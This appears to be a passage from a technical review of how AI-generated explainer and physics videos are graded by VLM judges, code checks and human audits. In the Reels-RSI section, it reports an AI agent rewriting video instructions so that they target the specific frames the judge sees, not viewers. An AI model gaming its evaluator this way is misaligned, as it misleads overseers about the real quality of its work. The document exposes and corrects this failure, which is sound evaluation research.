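JudgeFit, the method in *Each Judge Its Own Yardstick*, assumes that models differ in which physical errors they can detect. A judge model first describes, in free text, the errors it finds in 200 generated videos. A language model then groups these descriptions into a short list of error types, and the judge scores every video on each type from 0 to 5.

A simple statistical model then predicts human ratings of physical plausibility from those scores, which shows which error types are useful. The language model can drop a type whose scores have almost no relation to the human ratings, merge two types that the judge scores almost identically, redefine a type whose effect is unstable, or add one for errors that the list doesn't cover. A new list replaces the old one only if it predicts the ratings better and its scores capture more than a general impression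 of how bad each video looks. Most of the improvement comes within two rounds.

The researchers tested 16 judges on another 100 videos. The judges' predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.239 with human ratings when the criteria were four fixed areas of physics. Fitted lists raised the correlation to 0.315, a gain of 32%, and every judge improved. The judges' first lists, before any refinement, gave nearly half of that gain, with a correlation of 0.274.

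With only 100 test videos, a correlation of this size has a margin of error of almost 0.2, so the smallest individual gains, such as 0.012 for MiMo-v2.5, are weak evidence of improvement. The evidence is stronger when the judges are taken together, because all 16 improved, although they all graded the same videos. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning, still reached a correlation of only 0.484.

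Fitting can also remove necessary criteria when correctness depends on exact facts. A judge that can't see whether the square turned early will score that error almost at random, so the procedure will tend to drop the criterion. The remaining scores may then agree better with people's, even though none of them covers the early turn. Only two of the 16 fitted lists covered buoyancy, and only two covered surface tension. A developer has to compare the fitted list with the specification and find another check for whatever is missing.

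### Measurements that flag, a model that interprets

An overlap between two shapes is easy to measure, but it may be intentional. In *See Before You Code*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) therefore separate measuring overlaps from judging whether they are intended. They built OmniManim, a system that writes teaching animations in Manim, and they grade the finished videos from their pixels.

Software samples two frames per second and checks for four signs of overlap: moving content that covers a coloured shape, bounding boxes that overlap, shapes whose pixels meet once each shape has grown by one pixel, and lines that cross text. If any check finds something, Claude Opus 4.6 receives the start, middle and end of the suspicious segment along with the measurements, and labels the segment as a pass, a fail or intentional.

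The running example shows why both the software and the model are useful. When the circle is one pixel from the square, the enlarged shapes meet and the software reports an overlap. A model given the request can recognize that the contact was intended. But the model can review an error only after the software flags it, and at two frames per second, an overlap that lasts 0.2 seconds has a 40% chance of appearing in a sampled frame.

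Li and colleagues report that the VLM evaluation's results barely changed when they repeated it on a tenth of the material, but they don't report how often the "intentional" labels were right. The main overlap score doesn't use those labels. It depends only on the size, frequency and duration of the detected overlaps, so intentional overlaps lower it too.

Twenty students watched and rated videos for 60 of the 500 tasks, so their ratings can be compared with the automatic scores. Each table cell gives the automatic score, then the human score, both out of 100. Code2Video is the animation-writing system from the SGA tests.

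| Quality | Automatic grader | OmniManim | GPT-5.4 alone | Code2Video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from overlaps | Measurements | 76.3 / 74.1 | 62.8 / 57.8 | 59.8 / 42.0 |
| Layout | Measurements | 93.1 / 73.2 | 77.8 / 65.0 | 74.2 / 51.9 |
| Smooth motion | Measurements | 80.2 / 79.6 | 76.4 / 80.8 | 78.4 / 78.0 |
| Clear teaching | VLM | 73.0 / 85.9 | 64.2 / 85.5 | 71.2 / 73.2 |

The measurements rank the three systems in the same order as people do on overlaps and layout. They don't match people's ranking on smooth motion, but people saw hardly any difference between the systems there. The VLM scored Code2Video's teaching almost as high as OmniManim's and above GPT-5.4's, while people rated Code2Video's about 12 points below the other two. Three systems are too few to establish how reliable any of these scores is, but the results are consistent with using measurements for overlaps and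 treating VLM scores for quality with caution.

### A judge that may rank but not decide

*Reels-RSI* (Lin, 2026) goes further and limits what a VLM judge may do. In this system, an AI agent writes short explainer videos as code and tries to improve from one video to the next. The judge may compare videos, and models may propose lessons, but a lesson takes effect only after a person accepts it. A lesson can become a rule if a program can detect the mistake it addresses. Each rule comes with one example that it must reject and one that it must accept, and the system refuses any rule that gets either wrong.

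One lesson began with a puff of chalk dust that appeared before its cue. The animation library draws an element's starting state as soon as it builds the scene, so an element that starts visible and fades out later is on screen from the beginning unless the code includes a particular setting. Lin turned this into a short rule that searches the code for such fades.

Lin then ran the rule on every earlier video. It flagged four defects in two videos that a person had reviewed without noticing them. In one video, a ripple appeared too early, the same kind of fault as a square that turns too early. The rule found it without sampling frames, and a rendered frame confirmed it.

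The rules were less useful for new videos by a strong model. Claude Sonnet wrote eight videos with the rules switched off, and none contained a real violation. The weaker Claude Haiku made 30 violations in four videos with the rules off, and 5 in four videos with them on. One rule also flagged a map outline that was drawn correctly, and Lin had to narrow the rule.

The requirement for human approval also stopped a false lesson. The judge had reported a frame's size as 1,080 by 640 pixels, when it was 1,080 by 1,920. Its input was a sheet of sample frames, each shrunk to about 200 pixels wide. Another model turned the mistaken report into a proposed lesson about checking every frame's dimensions, but a person rejected it. A program could have read the correct size from the file.

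### How an 11–1 verdict fell apart

The most instructive failure in Lin's study was in a pairwise comparison. An agent rewrote the instructions for making videos, and the system made videos on eight topics with both the old and the new instructions. Claude Sonnet compared the two versions of each topic three times. It preferred the new version in 11 of 12 votes on the four topics used to develop the new instructions, and in 8 of 12 on the other four. The new instructions passed, and a person approved them after viewing the videos side by side.

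Lin later repeated the comparisons and split the votes by which video the judge saw first. The new version won all 48 votes when it came second and 14 of 24 when it came first. Overall, Claude Sonnet picked the second video 81% of the time, Claude Haiku 67% and Claude Opus 62%.

The original procedure swapped the order of the videos between votes, but each topic had three votes, and the new version came second in two of them. A judge that always picked the second video would therefore have preferred the new version 2–1 on every topic, or 8–4 over four topics. The result on the four topics not used for development was also 8–4.

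The informative votes are those where the new version had the worse position. It won 8 of 12 of these on the development topics and 6 of 12 on the others, which could easily be chance, so the votes don't establish whether the new instructions are better.

Lin's corrected procedure compares how often each version wins when it comes first. By this measure, the new version won five topics and tied three. This picks the same winner as giving both orders equal weight. If the new version wins a share *a* of the votes when first and *b* when second, the old version wins 1 − *b* when first, and *a* > 1 − *b* is the same condition as (*a* + *b*)/2 > 0.5. An even number of votes, half in each order, would therefore have avoided the unfair advantage. Votes that go to the second video whichever version it shows still shouldn't count as evidence, however many there are.

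The judge also missed a change in content. Lin read all sixteen scripts and found that the new versions had dropped thirteen facts and added six. A video about the seasons no longer mentioned that the Earth is closest to the Sun in January. The judge received still frames and a storyboard summary, so it had little chance of detecting these changes. A program could have searched the scripts for each fact, but nobody had listed the facts each topic needed.

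One of the agent's edits was aimed at the judge rather than at viewers. It required the camera position to differ between the frames at 30%, 60% and 92% of each scene, which were the frames the judge received. A person rewrote the instruction to ask for a picture that keeps changing until the narration ends.

In a second round, with the corrected procedure, another rewrite won all four development topics but only two of the four new topics. It passed the automatic test, but Lin decided not to adopt it because an even split on new topics did not justify changing the instructions.

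Lin is the study's only author and also built the system. The study covers only 111 videos, and models from one family wrote the videos, judged them and proposed the lessons. Lin did not collect preferences from a group of viewers, and only one lesson went all the way from a mistake in a video to a new rule. The study is good evidence that these failures happen, but it does not establish how often they happen.

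### Grading the circle and the square

These results suggest a way to grade the running example. A person first settles what the request left open, because neither a program nor a model can determine it. The person sets the tolerances for contact, waiting and timing, and decides whether the square's corner may cut into the circle as it turns.

If the animation comes from code, the work can be divided like this:

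| Question | Who or what answers it |
|---|---|
| Did the circle move right and stop at the square? | Code, from the positions in every frame |
| Did the square wait, then turn 90 degrees clockwise? | Code, from the angles and times in every frame |
| Did anything else move, vanish or leave the screen? | Code |
| Can a viewer see the circle and the square? | A VLM, from full-size frames, with a person reviewing any doubt |
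| Which of two correct versions looks better? | A VLM, with both orders counted equally |
| Is an unexpected but plausible version acceptable? | A person |

The checking program needs its own tests, as in Reels-RSI. It should reject a clip if the turn starts at 1.8 seconds instead of 2.0, the circle stops five pixels short, or the turn is anticlockwise. It should accept a clip with a blue circle or slower movement, since the request rules out neither.

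The grader rejects any clip that fails a tested code check, whatever score the VLM gives it. If the clip passes the code check but the VLM flags a problem, a person reviews the clip. At about two minutes each, 100 reviews take a little over three hours.

For a pixel-generated video, a tracker has to supply the positions and angles first. It should use every frame, because at 30 frames per second a one-second quarter turn rotates the square by only 3 degrees per frame, which makes the direction clear. Contact is harder to measure, because the error in the measured gap can be as large as the gap. Averaging over the frames after the circle stops may help little, because the detector is likely to make the same error in frames that look alike. A person should judge the close cases from an enlarged crop.

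A VLM can label frames when the tracker fails, for example because the drawing style is unusual. It should describe one frame at a time without seeing the expected order, and code should then compare the times. Its labels are provisional until someone measures how often they are wrong.

### Auditing the model

The audit requires a sample of clips with reliable labels. The checking program can label timing and positions in code-rendered clips, but people have to check pixel-generated clips frame by frame around the moment of contact, because someone watching at normal speed may also miss a timing error of a fifth of a second.

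The sample must include clips that the VLM rejected. Suppose it accepts 300 of 1,000 clips, and people check 100 accepted and 100 rejected ones. They find 15 faulty clips among the accepted and 10 correct clips among the rejected. The accepted group then contains about 255 correct and 45 faulty clips, and the rejected group about 70 correct and 630 faulty ones. That gives a sensitivity of 255/325, or 78%, and a specificity of 630/675, or 93%. The 200 checked clips alone would give 89% and 86%, because rejected clips are underrepresented in the sample.

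These totals can hide a type of fault that the model always misses, so the audit should also count misses separately for direction, position, order and angle. If the sample contains few early turns, the developer can add some deliberately, but should report them separately from the generator's own errors. If the model catches all of 30 early turns, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%. Catching all of 60 would lower that limit to about 5%.

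The developer should also run the model on harmless changes, repeat some requests unchanged and, for comparisons, reverse the order of the items. Clips used to improve the prompt can't serve as the final test, so JudgeFit kept 100 videos separate. If the error rates are stable, the developer can use them to correct the reported pass rate. A new generator, judge model, prompt or frame rate can change the error rates, so the developer needs a new sample after any of these changes.
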